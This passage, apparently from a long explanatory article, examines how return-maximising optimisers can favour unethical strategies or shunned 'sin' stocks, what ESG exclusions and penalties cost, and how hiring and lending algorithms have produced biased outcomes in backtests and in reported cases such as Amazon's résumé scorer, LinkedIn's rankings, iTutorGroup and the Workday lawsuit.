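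The relevant tail is that of returns across strategies, which may not resemble the fat tails of daily price changes. Beale and colleagues therefore advise owners and regulators to sample the strategies and check how their returns are distributed. In their simulations, 10% of 10,000 strategies were unethical, and these had an average return half a unit higher than the others and 20% more spread. The strategy with the highest return was unethical 87% of the time when returns were normally distributed (standard deviation 1) and 50% of the time when they had moderately fat tails.

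An inspector can use the same effect by reading the top-ranked strategies first. In the normal simulation, 77 of the 200 highest-ranked strategies (about 39%) were unethical, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 200.

### Must unethical strategies look better?

The mathematics is sound, but the premise that unethical strategies look better needs separate justification. Beale and colleagues suggest that someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable but unethical. This is plausible for a pricing system, which can always add a hidden fee, but less convincing for a choice among 500 listed companies, where a firm that pollutes may also be badly run. If unethical strategies averaged one standard deviation worse than ethical ones, the best of 1,000 would be unethical in only about one in 4,000 searches, so optimising would rarely select one.

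Even if unethical strategies have lower returns on average, an optimiser can still choose one if their returns vary more. If their average return were one standard deviation lower but their returns varied 50% more, the best of 1,000 strategies would be unethical about 3% of the time, and the best of a million about 40%.

Many of the strategies a program evaluates can be nearly identical, such as insurance prices that differ by a penny, so it can have far fewer independent chances to find something extreme than the raw count suggests. Beale and colleagues propose estimating the number of effectively independent strategies instead. Their model also covers the choice of a single strategy, whereas a portfolio optimiser spreads money over many stocks. For a portfolio, it matters more whether objectionable companies have higher expected returns, and there is a separate economic argument that they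 should.

### Shares that many investors refuse

Suppose a tobacco company's share will be worth $105 on average in a year, and buyers want a 5% return, so they pay $100. If many funds then refuse to own the company, the remaining investors must hold all of its shares, which is more than they would otherwise want. They will do so only at a lower price. At $99.06, the expected return is 6%, although nothing about the company's business has changed.

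Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, derive this effect for a whole market. They give each company *n* a score *g<sub>n</sub>*, positive if it benefits society and negative if it does harm, and assume that some investors enjoy owning the former and dislike owning the latter. The expected return above cash is then

$$\mu_n=\beta_n\mu_m-\frac{\bar d}{a}\,g_n$$

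The first term is the standard reward for risk, where *μ<sub>m</sub>* is the expected return of the whole market above cash and *β<sub>n</sub>* measures how strongly the stock moves with the market. In the second term, *d̄* is the average strength of investors' ethical taste and *a* is their aversion to risk. A harmful company has a negative *g<sub>n</sub>*, so the second term raises its expected return. Pástor and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to say, "I don't care about ESG, so I just hold the market." An investor who is indifferent to ESG should hold more than the market's share of harmful companies, and the same applies to an optimiser with no ethical term.

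The size of the effect depends on the share of wealth that ethical investors own. If they own half of all wealth and would each give up as much as 2% a year to hold the portfolio they prefer, everyone else in this model earns 1 percentage point a year more than market risk would justify. If they own only a fifth, the gain falls to 0.16 points.

*Responsible Investing* (Pedersen, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski, 2021) gives an example of a market with ten industries, one of them objectionable. Ethical investors buy 30% of the shares in the other nine and none in the objectionable one, which raises its expected return by 0.23 percentage points relative to the rest. If the difference were permanent, the price of the objectionable industry's shares could fall by about 7%.

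Other estimates are much smaller. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) calculates the effect from the share of money that avoids the companies, the companies' share of the economy, and how closely their stocks move with the rest of the market. *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, puts the estimated rise in the required return at 0.0035 percentage points, or 0.08 using a trade group's generous count of ethical money. The effect is small mainly because the avoided stocks behave so much like others. Knowledge at Wharton quotes van Binsbergen as saying that some investors will hold more of them "for almost no inducement".

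This similarity makes an optimiser's holdings more sensitive to small differences in expected return. Take two stocks that each have an annual volatility of 20% and whose expected returns differ by 0.08 percentage points, and set *λ*, the risk aversion in the textbook portfolio formula, to 4. If the stocks move independently, the optimiser's holdings of them differ by only 0.5% of the portfolio. If their correlation is 0.9, the holdings differ by 5%, because replacing one stock with the other adds little risk. Even a small discount could therefore shift a portfolio noticeably if the expected returns were known exactly, but they never are. With 50 years of data on the same two highly correlated stocks, the typical error in the estimated difference would be about 1.3 points, 16 times the difference itself, so which stock the optimiser favours would depend mostly on luck.

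Another effect can counteract the discount. In Pedersen and colleagues' model, good conduct may predict higher profits, for example because a company wastes less or has better-motivated staff. If most investors overlook this, shares in well-behaved companies are underpriced, and an optimiser with the right data buys more of them. If investors notice, the advantage disappears, and if many also pay extra for good conduct, it becomes a disadvantage. Maximising returns can therefore favour either ethical or unethical companies, depending on what other investors know and value.

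Past returns can be misleading even if the discount is real. Pástor and colleagues show that when ethical tastes strengthen unexpectedly, investors move money into responsible companies and raise their share prices. An optimiser trained on those years would favour ethical stocks even though their expected future returns had fallen. Excluded industries' returns in one period may therefore be a poor guide to their returns in the next.

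### Fines and reputation in the price

If investors expect a company to pay fines or lose customers, they will pay less for its shares. Its expected return after those losses may then be ordinary, in which case an optimiser would not favour the company.

Rare penalties may not appear in past data. Suppose that a stock has a 2% chance each year of losing half its value in a scandal, and an expected return of 5% with that risk included. In a year without a scandal it must return about 6.1%. There is a better than even chance that 30 years of data contain no scandal, and an optimiser trained on such data would estimate the expected return at about 6.1% instead of 5%. Real penalties can be large. Beale and colleagues cite a newspaper count of $276 billion in fines and compensation for misconduct at Western banks, of which $62 billion was for payment protection insurance.

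Part of a higher return may also compensate investors for a risk they bear. In an extension of their model, Pástor and colleagues assume that investors dislike climate change itself. Polluting companies tend to lose value when the climate outlook worsens, perhaps because governments respond with stricter rules, so investors demand a higher return for owning them. An optimiser that measures risk only by price swings would count the higher return but not the climate risk behind it.

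An optimiser that forecasts penalties correctly can still choose misconduct, because it treats penalties only as an expense. Suppose that a mis-selling scheme would earn $15 million before penalties and has a 10% chance of bringing a $100 million fine. Its expected profit is $5 million, so a system that maximises expected profit will choose it over an honest scheme that earns $4 million. Harm that nobody will ever punish doesn't reduce expected profit, and it doesn't count as unethical under Beale and colleagues' economic definition.

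### What an exclusion costs

Excluding investments can never improve the best value of the original objective, because it only removes options. A common measure of the loss is the fall in the Sharpe ratio, which measures risk-adjusted return. When stocks move independently, the highest attainable Sharpe ratio is the square root of the sum of the stocks' squared Sharpe ratios.

Suppose that every stock has a standard deviation of 20%, and that the expected return above cash is 6% for one tobacco stock and 5% for each of the others. The individual ratios are 0.3 and 0.25. With three stocks in all, the best portfolio has a ratio of √(0.3² + 2 × 0.25²) = 0.46, and excluding tobacco lowers it to √(2 × 0.25²) = 0.35. The loss is much smaller when there are 100 stocks to choose from:

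| Stocks available | Tobacco's share of the best stock portfolio | Sharpe ratio with tobacco | Sharpe ratio without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, uncorrelated | 37.5% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 100, uncorrelated | 1.2% | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.7% |
| 3, each pair with correlation 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 100, each pair with correlation 0.5 | 21% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.1% |

The assumption of 100 uncorrelated stocks is unrealistic, since no investor can diversify so well. If the stocks are correlated, the loss from excluding the tobacco stock is still only 2%. But without the exclusion, the optimiser would have put a fifth of the money into tobacco, because it has the best forecast and the other stocks add little diversification to one another.

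A longer exclusion list lowers the Sharpe ratio more. Pedersen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that removing 10% of available stocks lowers it by about 5%, and removing 20% by about 10%. They compared this with their own estimates for large US companies, using conservative accounting as a sign of good governance. Removing the 20% with the worst governance scores lowered the ratio by over 25% for an investor who also wanted a high average score, partly because the investor could no longer bet against those companies.

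### Exclusions, penalties and average scores

An investor can write an ethical preference into the formula as an exclusion, a penalty or a minimum average score. The three uncorrelated stocks above show how much the choice matters. Give the tobacco company an ethical score of 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.9, and set *λ* to 4, which makes the unrestricted optimiser invest exactly all the money:

| Rule in the formula | Money in tobacco | Average score of the stocks held | Sharpe ratio |
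|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.57 | 0.464 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 33.4% | 0.60 | 0.462 |
| Penalty of 2 points on tobacco's forecast | 25% | 0.64 | 0.455 |
| Exclusion of tobacco | 0% | 0.85 | 0.354 |

Under the average-score rule, the optimiser moves only a little money into the well-rated stocks and keeps a third of the total in tobacco. Pedersen and colleagues use these same scores to argue that an investor may not regard a portfolio of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 as equivalent to one of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, although the averages are equal. They suggest a steeper penalty, which squares each holding and divides the result by the company's score. If the holdings are equal, this penalty is about 2.5 times as large for the first portfolio as for the second.

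A high enough forecast return can offset a penalty. If more investors shunned tobacco and its forecast rose from 6% to 8%, the 2-point penalty would bring it back to 6%, and the optimiser would again hold 37.5% in tobacco. A penalty therefore suits a client who wants less tobacco if the cost is moderate, but not one whose mandate forbids it. Garrido-Merchán, González Piris and Coronado Vaca (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization of ESG Financial Investments*, build such a penalty into the Sharpe ratio and note that it makes poorly rated portfolios less attractive without ruling any of them out.

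The strength of a penalty can be hard to judge from its formula. In *ESG-Valued Portfolio Optimization and Dynamic Asset Pricing*, Lauria, Lindquist and colleagues (2022) take a weighted average of a stock's daily return and its ESG rating. They rescale the rating to run from −1 to 1 and divide it by 255, roughly the number of trading days in a year. With a weight of just 5% on the rating, the difference between the best and worst possible ratings is worth about 10.5 percentage points of return a year.

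Exclusion is the only one of these rules that guarantees no money goes into tobacco, but it doesn't guarantee a better average score. In Pedersen and colleagues' estimates, the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio had an average governance score 2.25 standard deviations above the typical company's. After they excluded the worst-scoring 20% of companies, the best portfolio's score fell to 1 standard deviation above. The unrestricted investor had been short-selling badly governed companies (betting that their share prices would fall) and using the proceeds to buy more of the well-governed ones.

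Penalties and average-score rules also depend on what the ratings measure. Garrido-Merchán and colleagues point out that agencies rate companies against others in the same industry, so a cigarette maker can score well by being better than other cigarette makers. Lauria and colleagues looked at one provider's 0-to-100 ratings for 29 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. None scored below 50 in any year from 2018 to 2020, so a rule requiring a score of at least 50 would have excluded none of them.

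## Algorithms run on past hiring, lending and market data

Whether a hiring or investment formula goes wrong depends on empirical facts, such as whom a company hires after interviewing them, or whether tobacco shares really earned more than others. Researchers can check some of these facts by running an algorithm on old records and comparing its choices with the ones people made, which investors call a backtest. A backtest costs little and can cover tens of thousands of decisions, but it shows only what the algorithm would have chosen, not how people and markets would have responded. Applicants might have rewritten their CVs to suit the software, rival lenders might have undercut the algorithm's interest rates, and heavy buying would have moved share prices.

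### Interviews at a large American company

Li and colleagues tested their exploration bonus on 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. About 200 people applied for each opening. Recruiters rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone, and nine in ten interviews ended without a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

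The researchers first trained an ordinary supervised-learning model on the 2,617 people whom recruiters had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, each labelled by whether they were hired. They then ran it on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, 100 at a time, and after each batch added the known results of its choices to its training data. The exploring model started from the same predictions and added the bonus for unfamiliar features.

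Two variants treated race differently. One was an exploring model without access to race, ethnicity or sex, and the other was a supervised model with a quota that required its selections to match the make-up of the applicant pool. Every method chose about as many people as the recruiters did.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Hires per 100 interviews | Lowest impact ratio |
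|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | | |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 10 | 0.60 (Black or Hispanic) |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 32 | 0.22 (Black or Hispanic) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 27 | 0.40 (Asian) |
| Exploring model without race or sex | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | slightly under 27 | 0.73 (white) |
| Supervised model with quota | 18.6% | 23.7% | 57.7% | about 10 | 0.59 (white) |

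The impact ratios are calculated from the shares in the table, with Black and Hispanic applicants counted as one group. The figures for hires per 100 interviews are estimates, except the recruiters'.

The supervised model roughly tripled the hiring yield (the share of interviews that lead to a hire) but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The drop probably came from the company's past hiring, since a model trained to predict hires learns the patterns in its records. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.4% of interviewees but under 5% of hires, so the company hired them after an interview at most about half as often as it hired others. The interviewers may have been prejudiced, or the candidates may have done worse in the interviews, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The same model raised the share of women among interviewees from 34% to 41%.

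Exploration reversed the result for Black and Hispanic applicants with only a slightly lower yield, but it does not ensure fairness to every group. Asian applicants had an impact ratio of 0.40 under the exploring model, which would warrant scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. They received small bonuses because being Asian was a very common trait in the data. When the model had no access to race, it gave them larger bonuses for less common features of their education and work history, and their share of selected applicants rose from 43% to 63%.

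The quota's poor yield is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant in every batch of 100, even when a batch had no strong ones. That can't be the whole reason, because White and Asian applicants still received 81 of every 100 interviews, and at the supervised model's usual rate those interviews alone would have produced 26 hires. The estimate may just be noisy.

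### Applicants whom nobody interviewed

The company never interviewed most of the applicants the algorithms chose, so nobody knows whether it would have hired them. Li and colleagues estimated this in three ways.

The simplest comparison looked only at applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. The researchers ranked them by each algorithm's score and by a model of the recruiters' preferences, then took the top half of each ranking. The company hired 17% of those who were in the top half of only the supervised model's ranking, and 7% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiter model's. The exploring model did about as well as the supervised one. But recruiters may have added value earlier by rejecting unsuitable applicants, who never reached this sample.

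To cover everyone, the researchers reweighted the interviewees so that they stood in for similar people without interviews:

$$\text{yield}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a(x)}{p(x)}\,y\;\Big|\;\text{interviewed}\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the company hired the person, *a(x)* is 1 if the algorithm would have interviewed someone with features *x*, and *p(x)* is the chance that recruiters would have interviewed them. An interviewee who had a 1 in 20 chance of an interview counts 20 times, and one who had a 1 in 4 chance counts 4 times. This calculation produced the yields of 32% and 27%.

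Reweighting works only if recruiters had no useful information that the data leave out. They had little, because they never met the applicants and the company's software reduced each application to standard fields. They could see which university an applicant attended, though, while the data record only its rank. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the choices of strict and lenient recruiters could be compared. If recruiters could spot quality that the data don't capture, the strict ones should have picked better people, but their picks were no better than those of the lenient ones.

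Random assignment also allowed a third estimate, based on applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-median exploration scores and 6.3% of those below the median. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are small compared with their sampling error. The difference by race was much clearer, with Black or Hispanic applicants making up 4.5% of the borderline group with high supervised scores and 13.9% of the group with low scores. The evidence that ordinary supervised learning would have made this company's interviewees less racially diverse is therefore stronger than the evidence on the size of the gain from exploration.

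A backtest also suits exploration less than any other method, because an exploring model learns from the results of its own choices. Suppose the model picks 50 theatre graduates, but recruiters interviewed only five of them. It can learn from only those five, so it remains uncertain about theatre graduates and keeps giving them a bonus. The Black and Hispanic share of the model's choices did not fall over the 16 months. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants did well enough to keep being chosen, but slow learning might also be part of the reason.

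Getting hired also doesn't mean that someone will do the job well. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. Among hired people with ratings, those whom recruiters would have been most eager to interview were, if anything, less likely to get the top rating. This doesn't support the idea that recruiters accepted a lower hiring yield to get better workers.

### Who gains when software predicts default

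Lenders have a similar gap in their records, since nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But their training label is better than an employer's because repayment doesn't depend on a manager's opinion of the borrower, although it may depend on the interest rate the lender charged.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), the best-known backtest in lending, compared two estimates of each American mortgage borrower's default risk, one from a traditional statistical model and one from machine learning. It used 9.4 million loans from 2009 to 2013 and counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. Machine learning gave a lower risk estimate than the traditional model for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the Stone Centre's plain-language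 summary, also titled *Predictably unequal?*

This could happen in two ways without the model using race. A traditional model might treat every extra $1,000 of debt as adding about the same risk. If risk climbs steeply at high levels of debt, and Black borrowers more often have high debts, a more flexible model will raise their estimated risk. Or the model might combine harmless-looking facts, such as income and loan type, to predict the borrower's race well, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. They attribute most of the change to flexibility. If they are right, removing proxies for race would leave most of the gap in place.

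A lower risk estimate helps a borrower only if lenders respond by charging a lower interest rate. Fuster and colleagues added a simple model of how competing lenders set rates, and found that machine learning widened the differences in rates between and within racial groups. This goes further than a backtest alone, but it relies on assumptions about how lenders react.

A newer audit tested the predictions of software already in use and found errors in the opposite direction for Black borrowers. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through an American online platform that approved and priced loans automatically. They used a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, and if one group's loans earn more, the lender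 has been overcharging that group for its risk. The measure of profit is the yearly rate *r* that solves

$$P=\sum_{t=1}^{36}\frac{R_t}{(1+r)^{t/12}}$$

where *P* is the money lent to the group and *R<sub>t</sub>* is what it repaid in month *t*. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform was in effect giving Black borrowers and men a discount.

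Profit is a better guide to a lender's fairness than default rates, which can differ between groups even when the lender is fair. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and lends to everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most accepted applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default about four times as often under the same rule.

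Coots and colleagues checked two possible innocent explanations for the difference in profit. The first was that the platform deliberately aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned more. The second was that these borrowers shopped around and accepted only bargains. To test this, the researchers estimated what profits would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained.

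Miscalibration, meaning that predicted risks don't match actual default rates, explains the gaps better. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same features, without race or sex. It clearly underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but raised the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer only from 66.5% to 66.7%, so an audit of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The correction would cut the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. American law forbids this correction because the lender would be using race and sex to make decisions.

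The two studies are compatible because Fuster and colleagues compare a new model's estimates with an old model's, while Coots and colleagues compare estimates with whether borrowers defaulted. Machine learning could raise the estimated risk of many Black borrowers and still leave it too low. Calibration also doesn't explain why one group defaults more often. Coots and colleagues mention that some borrowers have less help from family and friends when money is short, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

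Their test covers only loans that the platform made, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass. The platform also didn't record race but estimated it from surnames and addresses, which probably makes the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

Who gains from machine learning also depends on what it replaces. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a machine-learning model with a widely used commercial credit score. Young, low-income and minority borrowers gained from the model because it handled poor-quality data better. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson similarly found, using records on 50 million people, that existing scores were less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, as Stanford GSB reports. They assessed people whom mortgage lenders had rejected by looking at how those people had repaid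 other debts, such as car loans, but employers rarely have equivalent data on the applicants they reject.

Gies College of Business (2025) describes an analysis of American mortgages from 2018 to 2023 that compared large banks, small banks, credit unions, online lenders and other non-bank lenders. No type of lender consistently removed minority borrowers' disadvantages in approvals, interest rates and fees. These records of actual mortgage decisions don't identify software in particular as the cause of the disadvantages or the solution to them.

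### Did excluded industries return more?

Stock-market records don't have the gaps that hiring and lending records have, but researchers still disagree about what the history of excluded industries means.

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Hong and Kacperczyk proposed that a social norm against funding vice keeps some investors away from "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. They compared these companies with similar businesses, such as makers of food and soft drinks. From 1926 to 2006 the sin stocks earned about 2.5% a year more after adjusting for risk, according to a press release from NYU Stern, where Kacperczyk worked. For 1965 to 2006 the difference was 0.29% a month, or about 3.5% a year, a figure that Swedroe also cites in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*. An average of 1.3 analysts followed each sin company, against 1.7 for the comparison group, which fits the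 idea that investors neglected sin stocks.

"Adjusting for risk" means comparing a stock's return with the returns of broad groups of companies that it tends to move with. Economists call the difference between two such groups a factor. A common version has five:

$$r-r_f=\alpha+b\,\text{MKT}+s\,\text{SMB}+h\,\text{HML}+p\,\text{RMW}+c\,\text{CMA}+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the stock's return minus the return on cash. MKT is the whole market's return minus the return on cash. The other factors are the returns of small companies minus large ones (SMB), cheap minus expensive (HML), highly profitable minus unprofitable (RMW), and those that invest cautiously minus those that expand fast (CMA). The coefficients measure how strongly the stock moves with each factor, *ε* is noise, and alpha (*α*) is the average return that the factors don't explain. Any premium a stock earns because investors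 shun it should appear in alpha.

The last two factors make a large difference, but economists added them to the standard model only in 2015, after Hong and Kacperczyk had published. Swedroe describes a study by Richey in which vice stocks had an alpha of 2.9% a year with the market factor alone, 2.8% with three factors, 2.5% with four and 0.1% with five. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, also concluded that sin companies earned more because they were unusually profitable and invested cautiously. "There is nothing mysterious about the performance of sin stocks," they wrote, as quoted in Financial Planning's *Moral scruples no obstacle to sin sized fund returns study says*. In Japan, sin stocks had no significant premium even with the market factor alone.

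In 2015, Adamsson and Hoepner had instead attributed the sin stock premium to small companies, whose shares did well whatever the companies sold. Alpha Architect's *Daily academic alpha sin stock premiums* (2016) summarises their reanalysis.

The two sides agree that sin stocks earned high returns but disagree about why, and factor regressions may not be able to settle it. If investors shun a tobacco company, it has to sell new shares at low prices, which gives it a reason to expand less. It will then look like a company that invests conservatively, and a regression may attribute to the CMA factor a return that came from being shunned. Blitz and Fabozzi's result shows that shunning isn't needed to explain the returns, but not that it had no effect.

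A model that looks for profitable, cautious companies will tend to buy tobacco shares even if their extra return has nothing to do with ethics, so the reason for that return matters less in optimisation than in economics. But the factor explanation does suggest that excluding tobacco shares should cost investors little, because the model can find other companies with the same qualities, whereas only shunned companies would offer a premium that came from investors shunning them.

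A direct test would let a return-maximising model choose stocks, then compare its holdings in each excluded industry with that industry's share of the market. The student thesis *Unmasking Sin Stocks* comes fairly close. It examines "smart-beta" strategies, which weight companies by fixed rules about qualities such as profitability instead of by size. Sin stocks had no unexplained extra return within these strategies, because the rules already accounted for what made them do well. This is indirect evidence about which stocks a model would hold, and machine learning may behave differently from simple rules.

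Assael, Carlier and Challet (2022), in *Dissecting the explanatory power of ESG features on equity returns by sector*, used machine learning to classify whether each of 2,429 European companies returned more or less over a year than its exposure to the market would imply. The model used ESG scores, company size, country and industry. High ESG scores generally went with higher returns among large companies and lower returns among small ones. A model optimised for returns on these data might therefore favour large companies with high scores and small ones with low scores. But the study explains each year's returns with scores for the same year, some of which the provider revised up to five years later, so an investor at the time could not have used them.

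Events since 2022 have renewed interest in energy and arms, two other industries that some funds exclude. American energy shares returned about 66% in 2022, while the S&P 500 lost about 18%. Shares in the German arms maker Rheinmetall rose more than tenfold between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2025. A model trained on these years would probably favour both industries. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine came as a surprise, and gains from a surprise are poor evidence of future returns. In 2023, energy shares lost about 1%, while the index gained about 26%.

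A few years of returns are too few to show whether the disputed 2.5-point premium exists. Suppose an industry's return typically differs from the market's by 10 percentage points a year, in either direction. After three years, the standard error of its average advantage is about 5.8 points, more than twice the premium. The premium would be two standard errors above zero only after about 64 years. Hong and Kacperczyk used 81 years of data, starting in 1926, but few fund managers train models on prices that old.

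### What an ESG screen costs a model-built portfolio

Lindsey, Pruitt and Schiller (2022), in *The Cost of ESG Investing*, measured the cost of ethical rules for an investor who already uses a rich statistical model. Traditional factor models often give each stock fixed coefficients, estimated from its past returns. Lindsey and colleagues used a method in which the coefficients change with the company:

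$$r_{i,t+1}=\beta_{i,t}^{\top}f_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{i,t+1},\qquad \beta_{i,t}=\Gamma^{\top}z_{i,t}$$

Here *z<sub>i,t</sub>* lists 50 facts about company *i* in month *t*, such as its size, debts, profits and recent price changes. The method learns a table of numbers, Γ, from all companies together and uses it to convert these facts into the company's sensitivities *β* to a few common factors *f*. It also estimates the factors instead of using standard ones. The researchers used the factors' average returns and how they move together to calculate the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, the measure of risk-adjusted return. They then applied ethical rules to it.

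Removing badly rated companies had little effect on average returns, and favouring well-rated ones had only modest effects. These results held with ratings from seven providers, with and without adjusting for industry. The researchers also put ethical preferences directly into the optimiser, using the formulas of Pástor and colleagues and of Pedersen and colleagues. Performance again barely changed for preferences of reasonable strength.

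This looks at odds with Pedersen and colleagues' estimate that excluding badly governed companies reduced the Sharpe ratio by over a quarter in one case. One likely reason is that their measure of governance, an accounting-based score, also helped to predict returns, so the exclusion ruled out useful bets. Lindsey and colleagues found that providers' ESG ratings added no information about common risks beyond the 50 facts already in their model.

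Some environmental scores, and some combinations of several providers' ratings, predicted returns that the common factors did not explain. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that prices don't fully reflect any one provider's view because investors disagree about what counts as good conduct. They think mispricing can appear where more investors agree, but add that the gains may have come from one-off surprises.

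Past data showing that shunning an investment costs little are a reasonable guide for a single fund too small to move prices. They are a less reliable guide for a rule that every fund must follow, because shunning on that scale would itself change prices.

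## Reported cases and lawsuits in recruiting

News reports and lawsuits, unlike backtests, concern systems that companies built for real applicants, but the public rarely sees the data, formula or scores. Among the best-known recruiting cases, Amazon's tool and LinkedIn's rankings learned their preferences from data, whereas a tutoring company allegedly wrote an age limit into its software. The largest lawsuit concerns Workday's tools, but nobody has yet shown whether they disadvantage anyone.

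### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job candidates from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The team trained each model to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

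By 2015 the company had realised that the models did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Any of the remaining terms could have been a proxy for sex. Executives lost hope for the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

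A shortage of women in the data doesn't fully explain the bias. If the label was "was hired", and Amazon had hired equal shares of its male and female applicants, the word "women's" would have said very little about who was hired. So either the label favoured men, which is label bias, or the models scored people by their resemblance to past applicants. The second is possible because the team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting. Dastin doesn't report which label was used, so the exact objective is unknown.

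Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. No rejected applicant has come forward, and nobody outside Amazon has tested the models.

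The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon later said that gender bias was not the only reason it ended the project, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The report is decent evidence that a model can learn to penalise women's résumés, but it doesn't show that anyone was denied a job because of the tool.

### LinkedIn's candidate rankings

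LinkedIn ranks candidates for employers' vacancies. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that these rankings had depended partly on how likely a person was to apply for a job or reply to a recruiter. This prediction is useful because recruiters don't want to write to people who never answer. But men tend to apply more readily for jobs beyond their qualifications, so the system recommended more men than women.

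This bias doesn't require any prejudice among employers, because the label came from the candidates' own behaviour.

LinkedIn found the problem itself and in 2018 introduced a second program that reorders the results. For each search it calculates *p<sub>g</sub>*, the share of matching candidates who belong to group *g*. It then requires the first *k* places on the list to satisfy

$$\text{members of group } g \text{ in the first } k \text{ places}\;\ge\;\lfloor p_g\,k\rfloor$$

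for every *k*, where the brackets mean rounding down. If 40 of 100 matching candidates are women, at least two of the first five and four of the first ten must be women. Where the original ranking falls short, the program moves up the highest-scoring woman not yet on the list.

LinkedIn's engineers reported in 2019 that the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no significant change in the company's business measures. That increase measures who appears in the results, not who gets hired. The method doesn't change the original scores, and it can't help women whom the search never counted as matching.

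### A rule that someone wrote

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued the company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency said that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 and denied wrongdoing.

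The rule the EEOC alleged in this case needed no machine learning, because the software only had to compare a date of birth with a limit. Commentators still often call it the agency's first settlement over AI in hiring. Someone had chosen to exclude older people, so the problem was not an objective that omitted fairness.

The case came to light through an accidental paired-résumé test. According to the EEOC, a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. One such pair is almost conclusive evidence of a fixed age limit, but it would reveal much less about a learned system that lowers older applicants' scores by a few points, because both applications in most pairs would get the same decision.

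### Can a software vendor be liable?

Workday sells personnel software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him. By his account, one of the jobs had requirements that mirrored those of the contract role he already held at Hewlett Packard, and the rejection for another arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts these allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

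The first major question was whether anti-discrimination law covers software vendors. The federal laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that Workday could count as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent of an employer who uses it to sort people by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

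Lin also imagined a vendor that secretly designed a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

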